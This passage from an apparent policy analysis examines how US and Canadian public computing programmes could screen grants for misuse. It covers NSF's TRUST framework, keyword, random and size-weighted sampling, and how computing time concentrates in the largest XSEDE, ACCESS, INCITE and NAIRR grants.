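Analysts in NSF's research security office handle the first two questions. For the third, NSF convenes a team of five or six people from the office that would fund the project, the research security office and its own experts in the field. Security specialists from other agencies can observe and advise when needed. According to Zhang, Keiser said there was "real concern" about letting anyone from outside NSF into the process.

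Keiser's flow chart shows that NSF sends a proposal to the team if it matches a selected funding programme or keyword, regardless of how much money it requests. The check comes after merit review, so the team reads only proposals likely to be funded. NSF was receiving more than 43,000 proposals a year in 2024 and funding more than 11,000, so the team can skip roughly three-quarters of them. Even so, Keiser told the National Academies committee that Zhang also addressed that the office was "very nervous" about reviewing every award this way.

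If the team finds a problem, NSF tries to fix it rather than reject the proposal. It might ask researchers to give up a worrying source of funding, or to report more often so that officials notice if the work moves in a dangerous direction. Keiser argued that rejected researchers might find the money elsewhere, much as people who are refused computing time might rent it.

NSF planned three phases. The first, a pilot on quantum research, began in fiscal year 2025. The second would apply the pilot's lessons and add other technology areas named in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the third would cover all of those areas and speed up the process. Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024) lists artificial intelligence, robotics, and semiconductors and high-performance computing among the later areas. High-performance computing here presumably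 means research on supercomputers rather than every project that runs on one.

It isn't clear how far this has got. In March 2025 Keiser said only that NSF might expand TRUST, depending on how the pilot performed. The Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), updated in February, still described it as a three-phase plan starting with quantum proposals. NSF does not appear to have announced the second phase or published results from the first. It still seems to be using the framework, though. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance*, written after the July 2026 letter, tells researchers that NSF assesses proposals with it and that work on critical or emerging technologies may get extra scrutiny. Money could be a problem, because the president's budget request for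 fiscal year 2027 would cut the office that runs TRUST by 26% (Zhang, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, 2026), although Congress rejected deep cuts to NSF the year before.

TRUST applies to proposals for NSF money, not to requests for computing time. Some ACCESS projects are supported by NSF awards that may have gone through TRUST, but others have different funders or none. ACCESS could still use the same method, since a computer can search thousands of abstracts in seconds.

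It is hard to find keywords that separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones. In the example with 2,000 small grants, a keyword that flagged 5% of them would have to capture 60% of their total danger for the flagged grants to be, on average, 12 times as dangerous as the average small grant. "Drug discovery" would catch the kind of project in which researchers had a model search for toxic molecules, but it would also catch many projects to find medicines.

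Congress once asked NSF for a list of research areas with national security implications. NSF advised against it, based on a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on sensitive matters. Keiser told the committee that JASON feared a list would lead to uniform rules, which would either restrict researchers too much or miss the less obvious risks. A keyword filter has the same weakness, but its mistakes do less harm if it is used only to choose which proposals someone reads.

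Applicants also write their own abstracts. At the same meeting Kelvin Droegemeier, a former head of the White House science office, predicted that researchers would word their proposals to avoid triggering the process. The worrying parts might then appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. Keiser replied that NSF's programme officers were contacting the research security office more often about possible problems. Most of these problems turned out to be harmless or easy to fix. That is reassuring about the proposals, but it also suggests that even knowledgeable people raise many false alarms.

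Lying in an abstract carries some risk. ACCESS publishes the titles and abstracts of approved projects, so colleagues can read them, and PIs must describe any significant change of plan in a final report. But a student who calls a toxin project "molecular property prediction" has written something vague rather than false, and few colleagues would notice. Selecting by subject is therefore better at finding honest researchers whose results somebody else could misuse than at finding people who are hiding their plans. That may be enough if the concern is dangerous biology that researchers describe openly.

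### Checking grants at random

A random check doesn't depend on anything the applicant writes, and applicants can't be sure of avoiding it, whatever the size of their grant.

Let *q* be the probability that the programme checks any given grant, and *n* the number of bad grants. Assume that the checks are independent of one another and that a check always exposes a bad grant. Each bad grant then escapes with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

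1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If five of 2,000 grants are bad and each grant has a 10% chance of being checked, the probability of checking at least one bad grant is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This takes around 200 checks. To raise the probability to 95%, the programme would have to check about 45% of its grants.

Reviewers miss things. If they recognised a bad grant only half the time, the effective value of *q* would fall to 5% and the chance of catching at least one to about 23%. Even with a 41% chance of catching at least one, the programme would catch an average of only 0.5 of the five bad grants and miss 4.5. If any one of the five could cause a catastrophe, random checks at this rate would give little protection.

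Random checks work better when catching one grant exposes others. If a group splits a large project into 20 small grants to stay below a size threshold, random checks at the same 10% rate have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. The programme would still have to recognise that grant as part of a larger project, which may be hard if each abstract looks harmless.

Random checks would also help provide the missing figures on how common misuse is. If a programme checked 200 grants at random and found no misuse, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of its grants were misused. A programme with 2,000 grants could still have nearly 30 misused ones.

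Only a random sample supports this kind of estimate. AAU lists "enhanced spot checks" among the US Defense Department's new measures for research it funds, and Congress has told the department to examine awards periodically. In October 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, announced that it had audited 30 universities and recorded more than 80 actions related to ending ties with foreign organisations of concern, according to Newsroom America. Those figures would be a rough guide to the whole country if officials chose the 30 at random, but would tell us little about other universities if officials chose ones they already suspected.

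Random checks can trouble innocent people. In the example, at least 195 of the 200 checks would fall on harmless projects, and usually 199 or 200 would. The burden depends on what a check involves. The PI need never know that somebody has reread an abstract, but an interview or a request for code could take up days of a student's time. ACCESS could reduce the delay by checking small projects when they submit the progress report that releases the second half of their credits, but that would be too late to stop anyone who could do the damage with the first half.

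Random selection at least spreads the burden of review evenly. A researcher chosen at random has no reason to feel accused, while checks based on restricted lists fall mostly on people with links to a few countries.

### Giving larger grants a higher chance

Auditors often use a compromise between random and size-based selection, called sampling with probability proportional to size. In one common version, they treat every dollar in the accounts as a separate item, pick dollars at a fixed interval, and examine the invoice each chosen dollar belongs to. An invoice for $50,000 is ten times as likely to be picked as one for $5,000, and any invoice larger than the interval is certain to be picked.

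A computing programme can do this with credits. If the earlier programme, with ten grants totalling 25 million credits, picks one credit in every five million, the Maximize grant of 18 million is certain to be reviewed. The Accelerate grant has a 60% chance, the Discover grant 24%, and each Explore grant 8%. On average the programme reviews 2.4 grants.

Sampling in proportion to size suits auditors, who want every dollar to have the same chance of examination because any dollar might be misspent. It suits a computing programme if harm is roughly proportional to computing time. If a small grant is as dangerous as a large one, an 8% chance for Explore grants is too low and an equal chance for every grant would make more sense. A programme that can't decide between these assumptions could set a minimum chance for small grants, but it would then have to do more reviews or check fewer mid-sized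 grants.

Groups also gain less from splitting projects under size-weighted sampling than under a fixed threshold. With a threshold of three million credits, a group that divides a four-million-credit project into ten Explore grants avoids a review that would otherwise be certain. With the sampling rates above, the single grant has an 80% chance of review. If the programme draws each grant independently, the chance that it reviews at least one of the ten small ones is still about 57%.

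## How much computing time the largest grants hold in the US academic record

A size threshold and size-weighted sampling save effort only if a few grants hold most of the computing time. The fullest public figures on this come from XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) adds up the allocations that XSEDE awarded from July 2011 to December 2016. It counts a project's time on each machine as a separate allocation, so a project with time on three machines appears three times.

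### Five and a half years of XSEDE grants

XSEDE made 13,226 allocations in this period, totaling 7,921 million service units (SUs). One SU was one core-hour on nearly all its machines. Each group's share of the time awarded is its SUs divided by the total. Simakov and colleagues also report what percentage of its time each group used, which is enough to calculate each group's share of actual use.

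| Grants, by size | Number | SUs (millions) | Share of time awarded | Share of time used | Grants never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% | 133 | 2,816 | 35.6% | 39% | None |
| Largest 5% | 662 | 5,470 | 69.1% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Largest quarter | 3,525 | 7,441 | 94% | 97% | 17% |
| Smallest quarter | 3,512 | 49 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 55% |
| All | 13,226 | 7,921 | 100% | 100% | 35% |

XSEDE awarded about 2,400 grants a year. Reviewing the largest 5%, about 120 a year, would have covered 69% of the computing time awarded. Extending the review to the largest quarter, about 640 grants a year, would have added another 25 percentage points. Reviewing the smallest quarter would also have taken about 640 reviews a year, but would have covered 0.6% of the time. The average grant was about 600,000 SUs, 12 times the median of 50,000.

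Use was even more concentrated than awards, because people with small grants often never ran a job. More than a third of grants went unused. Simakov and colleagues write in their summary that only 10% of allocations went unused, but that figure is a share of computing time. A programme that reviewed small grants only after someone first logged in could have skipped more than half of the smallest quarter of grants.

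The totals include renewals and supplements. If Simakov and colleagues added these to the original grant, some of the 133 largest grants combine several yearly awards to one project, and a programme that reviewed every award would have had to do more than 133 reviews.

A project can also use more than its grant. One project with a grant of 3 million SUs on the Open Science Grid, a pool of computers suited to huge numbers of small jobs, overran its account by more than 2,000%, probably because the grid's operators allowed it. It used more than 60 million SUs, while the median grant in the top 1% was 17.1 million. A programme with a size threshold would therefore have to track projects' usage as well as their grants.

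XSEDE's merit-review panel handled three types of grant, recorded as TRAC, XRAC and Research, which together made up 31% of allocations and 89% of SUs. Startup grants, for researchers trying out a machine, made up 41% of allocations and 4% of SUs. These percentages could be off by a point or two because the figures by type don't quite add up to the overall totals. Experts were already reading the requests for roughly nine-tenths of the computing time. XSEDE could have added a question about misuse to those reviews, which covered about 750 grants a year.

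People used the largest grants for fairly ordinary work. Simakov and colleagues compared users in the top 1% of allocations with all XSEDE users. The top users' jobs used more cores on average (136 against 88) but ran for about the same time, a little over three hours. These users were more likely to run well-known packages, such as WRF for weather and NAMD for molecules, and less likely to run code that Simakov and colleagues couldn't identify. A risk reviewer would find a familiar package easier to assess than a group's own code, although the same molecular software can simulate a medicine or a toxin.

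### Whether mixing machines distorts the figures

These totals add SUs from machines of very different speeds. XSEDE had a common unit, equal to one CPU-hour on an early cluster. ACCESS's *Data Catalog* explains that the conversion factors came from benchmark results. Simakov and colleagues list the factors but leave the grant statistics in each machine's own SUs.

An SU on Comet, a machine in San Diego, was worth about three times as much computing as an SU on Kraken, an older machine. Kraken's grants averaged 2.5 million SUs, more than four times the overall average, so many of the 133 largest grants were probably on Kraken. Kraken supplied about 25% of all SUs awarded, but only about 14% after conversion to the common unit. After conversion, some of those grants would stand out less, and the share held by the largest grants could be somewhat lower.

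But most of the concentration would remain. All SUs on a single machine are worth the same, and the average grant was still about 13 times the median on Kraken, 9 times on Stampede and 12 times on Comet. The pattern also holds within fields. In the biological sciences, the average grant was about 759,000 SUs, 15 times the median. Even with a separate threshold for biology, which Heim and Anderljung's proposal would require, a few grants would still hold much of the time.

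Grants on GPU machines look smaller in these records than they were. One SU on XStream, a GPU machine at Stanford, converted to 85 common units, compared with 4.6 on Stampede. A 50,000-SU grant on XStream was therefore worth more than 900,000 SUs on Stampede. XSEDE awarded too little time on XStream for this to affect the totals much, but a threshold in unconverted SUs would have missed large grants on the machines that suit AI work.

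### "27% of projects, 73% of use"

Simakov and colleagues also report in their summary that 27% of XSEDE projects were responsible for 73% of the use. This figure ranks projects by their largest single job, so it is not the share used by the biggest 27% of projects. Reading it that way would make XSEDE look much less concentrated than the table does.

Simakov and colleagues use a method from Hart (2011), *Deep and wide metrics for HPC resource capability and project usage*. They define a project's "depth" as the most processor cores that any of its jobs used at once. They rank projects by depth and find the point where the percentage of projects below it equals the percentage of use above it. For XSEDE, this point was 1,023 cores. Of its projects, 73% never ran a larger job, and the other 27% did 73% of the computing. The 27% of projects and 73% of computing add up to 100 because of how the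 method picks the point.

A project that once ran a 2,000-core job for an hour therefore ranks above one that used ten million core-hours on single-core jobs. Ranking by depth could be useful to a programme concerned about the training of large AI models, because that work needs many processors at once. But it can't be used to estimate how much computing time a review of the largest grants would cover. The right figure for that is the 94% of computing time held by the largest quarter of grants.

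### Two curves that might describe grant sizes

Most programmes publish less detail than XSEDE did. If grant sizes followed a known distribution, anyone could estimate the largest grants' share of computing time from a couple of published figures, such as the mean and the median. The usual candidates are the Pareto and lognormal distributions.

In a Pareto distribution, the fraction of grants larger than *x* is

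(*m*/*x*)^α

where *m* is the smallest grant and α, the exponent, determines how quickly large grants become rare. If α is 1, doubling the size halves the number of grants above it. If α is 2, doubling the size leaves a quarter of them. As long as α is above 1, the largest fraction *p* of grants holds this share of the total:

*p*^(1 − 1/α)

The familiar rule that 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth corresponds to an α of about 1.16. A lower α means more concentration.

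In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Sizes tend to come out this way when several independent factors multiply together, as when a group needs a certain number of simulations, each on a certain number of cores for a certain number of hours. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. The mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), so a ratio of 12 gives a σ of about 2.23. The largest fraction *p* of grants then holds a share of

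Φ(σ − *z*)

where Φ(*y*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *y*, and *z* is the point that a fraction *p* of the curve lies above. For the top 1%, *z* is 2.33, and for the top 5% it is 1.64.

| | Top 1% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSEDE grants | 35.6% | 69.1% |
| Pareto matched to the top 1% (α = 1.29) | 35.6% | 51% |
| Pareto matched to the top 5% (α = 1.14) | 57% | 69.1% |
| Lognormal matched to mean and median (σ = 2.23) | 46% | 72% |
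| Lognormal matched to mean and variance (σ = 1.73) | 27% | 53% |

The grants do not follow a Pareto distribution, which would have the same α wherever it was measured. Here α is about 1.3 at the top 1% and 1.1 at the top 5%, and a Pareto distribution fitted at either point is far off at the other.

This doesn't quite rule out a Pareto curve, because statisticians often apply one only to the largest items. But the exponent, α, also changes among the larger grants. The median was 640,000 SUs in the largest quarter, 5.2 million in the top 5% and 17.1 million in the top 1%, so about 12.5%, 2.5% and 0.5% of all grants exceeded those sizes. These shares give an α of about 0.8 between the first two sizes and about 1.3 between the second and third. Within the top 1%, the ratio of mean to median suggests about 2.6. α therefore rises with grant size, whereas a Pareto curve requires it to stay constant.

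The lognormal fits better. With a σ of 2.23, it puts those three medians at about 600,000, 4 million and 15.6 million SUs, all fairly close to the actual values. But it overestimates the very largest grants. Under the lognormal, the top 133 grants would average over 27 million SUs, but they actually averaged 21 million. The largest of 13,226 grants would typically be about 290 million SUs, but the published variance of the top 1% implies that no XSEDE grant exceeded about 150 million. Chance could account for some of this, since about one in nine lognormal sets of that size would also have no grant above 150 million.

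Someone who knew only XSEDE's mean and median would therefore have overestimated the top 1% share by about ten percentage points and the top 5% share by about three. Those estimates are close enough for a rough plan to review the top 5%, but not for deciding whether reviewing only a handful of grants would be enough. *Allocations Awards and Usage for the NSF Cyberfrastructure Portfolio, 2004-2022* (Towns, 2023) lists the underlying awards, with each project's PI, abstract, dates and usage. Anyone could use this data to test these curves directly or to group the grants by PI.

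XSEDE's larger grants show no gap in size like the one Egan and Heim expected among commercial customers. Over the whole period, about 67 grants were above 17.1 million SUs, 330 were above 5.2 million and 1,760 were above 640,000, so moving a review threshold within this range would have changed how many grants were reviewed.

### Why the curve has this shape

Administrators' choices explain part of the pattern. The median Startup grant was 50,000 SUs, and so was the median grant to "campus champions", university staff who introduce colleagues to the machines. Many of these grants were probably set at a standard amount rather than by estimating each recipient's needs. The two types together made up about two-thirds of all grants, so they largely determined the overall median.

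If XSEDE had given each of these people another 50,000 SUs, the median would have roughly doubled and the fitted σ would have fallen to about 1.9. That would have lowered the lognormal estimate of the top 1% share from 46% to about a third, even with every large grant unchanged. Among panel-reviewed grants, the mean was only three or four times the median, so much of the gap between mean and median in the full record comes from including thousands of small starter grants.

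The size of a machine limits the size of the grants it can support. Trestles had 10,368 cores, enough for about 91 million core-hours a year, so a grant of 17.1 million core-hours would have taken 19% of its annual capacity. The same grant would have taken less than 2% of the annual capacity of Kraken, which had 112,896 cores. The largest grants were therefore practical only on a few machines, and Kraken and Stampede together supplied 59% of all the service units (SUs) XSEDE awarded.

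When computing time runs short, ACCESS cuts large requests by a greater percentage than small ones, which also holds down the largest grants. Suppose one group requests 40 million credits and another requests 4 million, and ACCESS cuts the first request by 40% and the second by 10%. The groups receive 24 million and 3.6 million credits, so a request ten times as large leads to a grant less than seven times as large. If XSEDE made similar cuts in these years, that would help explain why the largest grants fell short of the lognormal curve.

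Some of the largest projects may also have used Blue Waters, a separate NSF machine for the most demanding work, which isn't covered by the 13,226 allocations. Simakov and colleagues think Blue Waters partly explains why jobs on XSEDE's machines became smaller. A record of all NSF-funded computing in those years might have included some larger grants, and the largest grants might have held a higher share of the time.

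The concentration of computing time in the largest grants is therefore partly a result of policy, and it could change even if the applicants stayed the same. The largest grants' share would probably rise if a programme bought one very large machine or stopped trimming large requests.

### Concentration under ACCESS

White and colleagues did a similar analysis of ACCESS's first 16 months, September 2022 to December 2023, but measured time used rather than awarded and ranked people rather than grants. About 11,500 users ran batch jobs, which wait in a queue until the machine has room. Roughly a tenth of those users used about 90% of the computing time, compared with just under 80% for the top tenth of PIs.

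The difference between 90% and 80% doesn't mean that users are more unequal in any way that matters for risk. If each group has one student who runs nearly all the jobs and nine people who run a few, a tenth of users do nearly all the computing, even if every group uses the same amount. The figure for PIs would give a programme that approves projects a better idea of its workload.

That figure is fairly close to the one for XSEDE, where the largest tenth of allocations must have held at least 75% of the time awarded, given the shares held by the top 5% and the top quarter. But the XSEDE figure is based on allocations on single machines, and the other on everything a PI used, so comparing them can't show whether concentration rose or fell after 2022.

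On ACCESS's cloud machines, a researcher can keep a virtual computer running or use it interactively, instead of submitting batch jobs to a queue. White and colleagues found that cloud use was spread much more evenly across the types of grant than batch use, where Maximize grants and the older XSEDE Research grants dominated. Cloud use was small, at about 120 million ACCESS Credit Equivalents in 2023, compared with 2,600 million for batch jobs. A review of Maximize grants alone would therefore cover most of ACCESS's computing but much less of its cloud use. That could matter for misuse that needs a server running all the time, such as a fraudulent website.

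ACCESS does not appear to have published the share of computing time held by its largest grants in 2025 or 2026. In related figures, ACCESS reports that by June 2026 it had twice as many projects and PIs as XSEDE, and that its users had run 9.7 billion CPU-hours since the programme began.

Many of the newer projects do very little computing. ACCESS's *EC+ Quarterly Meeting Notes* from December 2025 describe a growing gap between the number of open projects and the amount of time used, with more projects that have used none. Participants suggested that ACCESS's easy application process had attracted people who didn't know what to do next. They thought projects had probably used more of their time under XSEDE, when getting a grant took more work.

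This makes comparisons between top percentages misleading. Suppose XSEDE had made another 13,226 grants of 50,000 SUs each. The 662 largest grants would then be the top 2.5% instead of the top 5%, and they would still hold 64% of the time. The programme would appear much more concentrated, even though the large grants were the same. The number of grants that hold a given share of the time is more useful for planning reviews, because it hardly changes in this example even though the total number of grants doubles.

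### Whether the same groups stay at the top

Small sets of users also dominated TeraGrid, the network of machines that preceded XSEDE. Hart (2011), in *Measuring TeraGrid*, analysed jobs run in 2008 and found this pattern in both the number of jobs and the amount of work.

The largest users may not have been the same people each year. If they were, a risk reviewer could get to know a few dozen groups and mostly check what had changed since the last review, rather than starting from scratch with each group every year.

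*Longitudinal user and usage patterns in the XSEDE user community* (Hart, 2012) tested the common assumption that a mostly fixed set of users stayed in a fairly fixed order. Large users tended somewhat to remain large, but there was much more movement than people assumed. *TAS view of XSEDE users and usage* (2015) describes a similar mixture, with large turnover every year and a core of users who stayed for many years.

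Reviewers would therefore probably see many familiar groups among the largest grants, along with a steady supply of new ones. A group that has just moved up from a small grant might deserve more attention than one that has run the same climate model for a decade. Reviewing long-standing groups less closely would save effort, but it assumes that their members and plans don't change.

Hart found that small projects were more often short-lived than large ones, so a programme that checks small grants at random once a year could easily miss projects that had already finished. Hart, Wernert and colleagues later found in *Measuring XSEDE* (2022) that many individuals still used the machines only briefly, but that a growing share of projects showed signs of more sustained use.

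### Grants, their leaders and the people who use them

The results so far depend on what counts as one item in the ranking. XSEDE allowed a PI only one allocation of each type, so ranking grants was almost the same as ranking PIs. ACCESS lets a PI keep separate projects for research, exploration and teaching, in addition to one for each funding award. Deems (2026), who formerly led ACCESS's allocations work, explains this in *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education*.

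A PI with four separately funded projects could therefore hold four grants of 3 million credits, the Accelerate limit. Each grant would rank well below a typical Maximize grant, but the PI's total of 12 million credits might be near the top of a ranking by PI. As more PIs hold several grants, the largest grants' share of computing time could fall even if the same people control just as much computing time.

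Ranking PIs has a weakness, because they often don't run the jobs themselves. Simakov and colleagues found that faculty members ran about 40% of XSEDE's jobs in 2011 but only about 10% by 2017, as the share run by students, postdocs and research staff grew. White and colleagues found that the number of users per PI kept growing through 2023, mainly because of graduate students. A review of the PI's record would therefore cover a shrinking share of the people who use the grant.

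Science gateways are an extreme case of this. During ACCESS's first 16 months, at least 35,185 people ran batch jobs through 25 gateways, about three times the number who ran such jobs directly. Gateway users accounted for 9% of batch jobs but only 3% of batch computing, averaging about 3,500 credits each, less than 1% of the ceiling for an Explore grant. The user count is uncertain because 13 of the gateways didn't report their users and anyone who used two gateways was counted twice.

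White and colleagues' ranking of users counts each gateway's shared account as one person. Counting each gateway user separately would bring the total to about 46,700 people. The heaviest tenth of the people with their own accounts, about 1,150 people, would then make up about 2.5% of the total but would still have used nearly 90% of the computing. Reviewing only their projects would cover most of the machine time but leave out more than 97% of users.

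That gap may matter to someone worried about biology, even though gateways use so little computing time. About 93% of gateway jobs were for projects in the biological sciences, and the busiest gateway was I-TASSER, which predicts protein structures. Programmes have also had trouble identifying gateway users. In XSEDE's records up to September 2017, only 4% of jobs from I-TASSER and 59% of those from Cipres, another large biology gateway, included information identifying the user.

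On the other hand, a gateway user has less freedom than someone with an account on the machine. Gateways usually offer a particular set of programs, and Simakov and colleagues found that gateway users ran a narrower range of software than other users. A reviewer could therefore examine what each gateway lets people do instead of examining each person. Deems counted just over 40 active gateways on ACCESS's machines in January 2026, so this would take about 40 reviews. This approach would work well for gateways that offer only harmless tools, but if a tool could help somebody design a toxin, the programme would still need to know who was using it.

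## Whether programmes for AI show the same concentration

The largest 5% of XSEDE's grants held 69% of its computing time, but those figures stop in 2016, before most of today's AI work began. In the US, researchers who need public computing for AI now often use the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers or the NAIRR, which started as a pilot in 2024. Canada awards time through a national competition in which demand for GPUs far exceeds supply. None of these programmes closely resembles XSEDE.

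### INCITE has hardly any small grants

The Department of Energy gives out 60% of the available time on its fastest machines through its INCITE programme (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). For 2026, INCITE chose 75 projects from 143 proposals (INCITE, 2025). They share Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora and Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory. Researchers and companies anywhere in the world can apply. Expert panels judge the science, and staff at each laboratory check that the project is technically ready for the machine.

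INCITE's fact sheets give the size of each grant. The index to the sheets lists 78 projects, three more than the announcement, and the table covers 76 of them. The table counts a project's time on each machine as a separate grant, as the XSEDE statistics did. Sizes are in node-hours, which aren't comparable between machines because the nodes differ.

| Machine | Grants | Smallest | Median | Largest | Share held by the largest quarter |
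|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 51 | 250,000 | 700,000 | 1,400,000 | 37% |
| Aurora | 36 | 100,000 | 790,000 | 3,000,000 | 48% |
| Polaris | 16 | 40,000 | 165,000 | 400,000 | 44% |

The largest quarter of XSEDE's grants held 94% of the time. Its average grant was 12 times the median, while the average grant on Frontier is only about 5% above the median. To cover 69% of INCITE's time, a programme would have to review 28 of the 51 grants on Frontier (55%) and 16 of the 36 on Aurora.

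INCITE makes almost no grants small enough for a size threshold to exclude. Its smallest, for a study of bubbles in turbulent liquids, was 64,000 node-hours on Polaris. Each Polaris node has four GPUs, so that is 256,000 GPU-hours, nearly six times what the average Maximize project received in ACCESS's 2024 round. Any GPU-hour threshold low enough to include the average Maximize project would therefore include every INCITE project.

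INCITE's managers could still review only their largest projects, but this would cover much less of the computing time than it could have at XSEDE. The five largest Frontier grants hold 16% of INCITE's time on that machine. Reviewing every project may be simpler, since INCITE's 75 projects a year are fewer than the 90 that ACCESS approved in that single Maximize round.

The narrow range is deliberate. According to Teknovation.biz, grants typically run from 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier and Aurora, with more for exceptional proposals. Of the 51 Frontier grants, 35 fall within this range and 12 are smaller, so the minimum isn't strict.

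### The AI projects within INCITE

Most INCITE projects simulate something physical, such as a supernova, a jet engine or a fusion reactor, and many of these also use some machine learning. At least eight projects mainly build large AI models, and together they hold about 17% of INCITE's time on Aurora and 7% on Frontier.

AuroraGPT, led by Rick Stevens of Argonne and the University of Chicago, is far larger than the other seven. It has the biggest grant on Aurora, 3 million node-hours. The team plans to train general-purpose science models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters on text, code and scientific data. The project had 920,000 node-hours at Argonne the year before, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2025 Award List*.

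Computing time for AI projects on Aurora is quite concentrated, even though time across INCITE as a whole is not. AuroraGPT has about 59% of the time granted to the five AI projects there. Five grants are too few to establish a pattern, and the figure depends on which projects count as AI. A drug-discovery team with 1.3 million node-hours will also train a model, using data from its own quantum simulations. Including that team would reduce AuroraGPT's share to 47%.

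Each Aurora node has six GPUs, so AuroraGPT's grant is about 18 million GPU-hours, more than four times what all 90 Maximize projects together received in 2024. Probably no ACCESS grant would have reached Egan and Heim's GPT-4-level threshold, but this one might. The comparison is rough because chips differ and large training runs rarely use them at full speed.

Several of the other AI projects work on biology, and their grants are middling or small by INCITE's standards. One team has 550,000 node-hours on Aurora to train a model that designs new proteins from instructions in ordinary language. Another has 400,000 to build a language model of whole genomes, and both grants are below Aurora's median. On Frontier, a team with 750,000 node-hours is training a 400-billion-parameter model to reason about networks of genes and proteins. These teams describe medical, agricultural and environmental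 aims, and nothing in their fact sheets suggests misuse. But a biosecurity specialist would presumably want to read about these three projects before any on supernovae, and a review of the largest quarter of grants on each machine would include none of them.

The fact sheets label 56 of 75 projects as new and 19 as renewals, which makes the turnover look higher than it is. A team simulating merging neutron stars counts as new for 2026, though it held an INCITE grant under the same title in 2025. A reviewer who wanted to spend less time on familiar groups would have to check earlier lists instead of relying on the label.

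### The rest of the time on the same machines

INCITE is one of several ways to get time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris. A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), receives 10% to 30% of the time on each, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). That leaves another 10% to 30% for everything else, including projects that the laboratories' directors approve at their discretion.

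ALCC grants vary more in size. The 26 projects on ALCF's list for 2025–26 received between 15,000 and 2 million node-hours at Argonne, with a median of 300,000. The seven largest received 62% of the total. The list doesn't separate Aurora from Polaris, so some of this spread may come from the difference between the machines.

If there is a tier of small projects, it is among the discretionary ones. ALCF says there are "many" of these and names a sample, but it doesn't give their total number or their hours. A risk review limited to INCITE would leave them all out.

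It would also underestimate some large users. Parviz Moin of Stanford leads a 2026 INCITE project on air inlets for aircraft engines, with 800,000 node-hours on Frontier. He also leads an ALCC project on a closely related problem, which received 1.7 million node-hours at Argonne and 1.6 million at Oak Ridge for 2025–26. A reviewer looking only at the INCITE grant would see about a fifth of his total node-hours. A size rule here would have to add up each person's grants across programmes.

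### NAIRR's grants come from many suppliers

The NAIRR, which Heim and Anderljung commented on while it was still a plan, is much closer to a programme for AI. Federal laboratories, university centres and more than 25 private and nonprofit partners contribute resources, so there is no single set of machines or unit of computing time. Researchers apply for whichever resources suit them. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) lists uses that range from hands-on courses for students to training models on large sets of medical images.

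Grants of computing time for AI can differ widely in size. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. NVIDIA lends at least four of its DGX computers for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. Each computer has eight GPUs, so NVIDIA's smallest grant comes to about 23,000 GPU-hours, which is larger than Baker's.

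In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made the fullest public estimate of NAIRR's computing. It multiplied the hours that the pilot had allocated on each machine by the machine's top speed, which gave a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations over roughly 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. CSET left out 750,000 hours that weren't assigned to a particular machine and assumed that every chip ran at full speed, which rarely happens.

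By this estimate, all the computing time NAIRR had allocated came to about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for a single model. CSET thought it would probably have been enough to train GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, but not GPT-4. No NAIRR project could have come close to Egan and Heim's threshold at the time. The whole pilot had by then allocated only slightly more hours than AuroraGPT's INCITE grant for 2026, which is on newer nodes.

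CSET also found that one machine, Oak Ridge's Summit, supplied 87.5% of the pilot's computing capacity, while the next two, Frontera and Delta, supplied about 4.5% and 4%. These are shares of hardware, and the projects' shares could have been quite different, partly because NAIRR could use Summit for only a limited part of its running time. But Summit was meant for projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine, so no more than five of that size could have run at once. A reviewer could have covered most of NAIRR's capacity by reading only the Summit proposals. Oak Ridge planned to shut Summit down in October 2024, so this approach would have worked for less than a year.

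The size of the largest grant, the median grant and the share of computing time going to the largest grants would show how concentrated NAIRR's allocations are. CSET calculated totals from the pilot's public project list, which gives each project's machine and hours, but didn't report the distribution across projects. Working that out would mean converting node-hours, GPU-hours and cloud credits into a common unit, and the conversion could matter as much as it did for XSEDE's GPU machines.

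NAIRR is growing. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. By September 2026 the number of projects had passed 800, according to NSF's announcement of a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). NSF's call for proposals offered a single award of $35 million, according to NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

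The centre will run the national portal, support users and take over suitable parts of the pilot. NSF says the centre will let more researchers and institutions take part but sets no target for the number of projects. If most of the newcomers are classes and first-time users, a rule such as "review the top 5%" would give reviewers more projects to review, and the added projects would mostly be smaller ones. The same would have happened if XSEDE had made more starter grants.

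NAIRR grants can also supplement INCITE grants. Pei Zhang's team at Oak Ridge has 650,000 node-hours on Frontier for an AI model of turbulence, and ORNL reports that the team also has a NAIRR allocation for the same model. Zhang said the combined hours would help the team build it.

### In Canada, much of the machine lies outside the competition

In the Canadian competition, as in ACCESS's Maximize tier, experts review large requests. For 2025 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 applications and awarded 416,260 core-years, or 59% of its CPU capacity. It also awarded 70% of its GPU capacity, measured in a unit that gives faster GPUs more weight.

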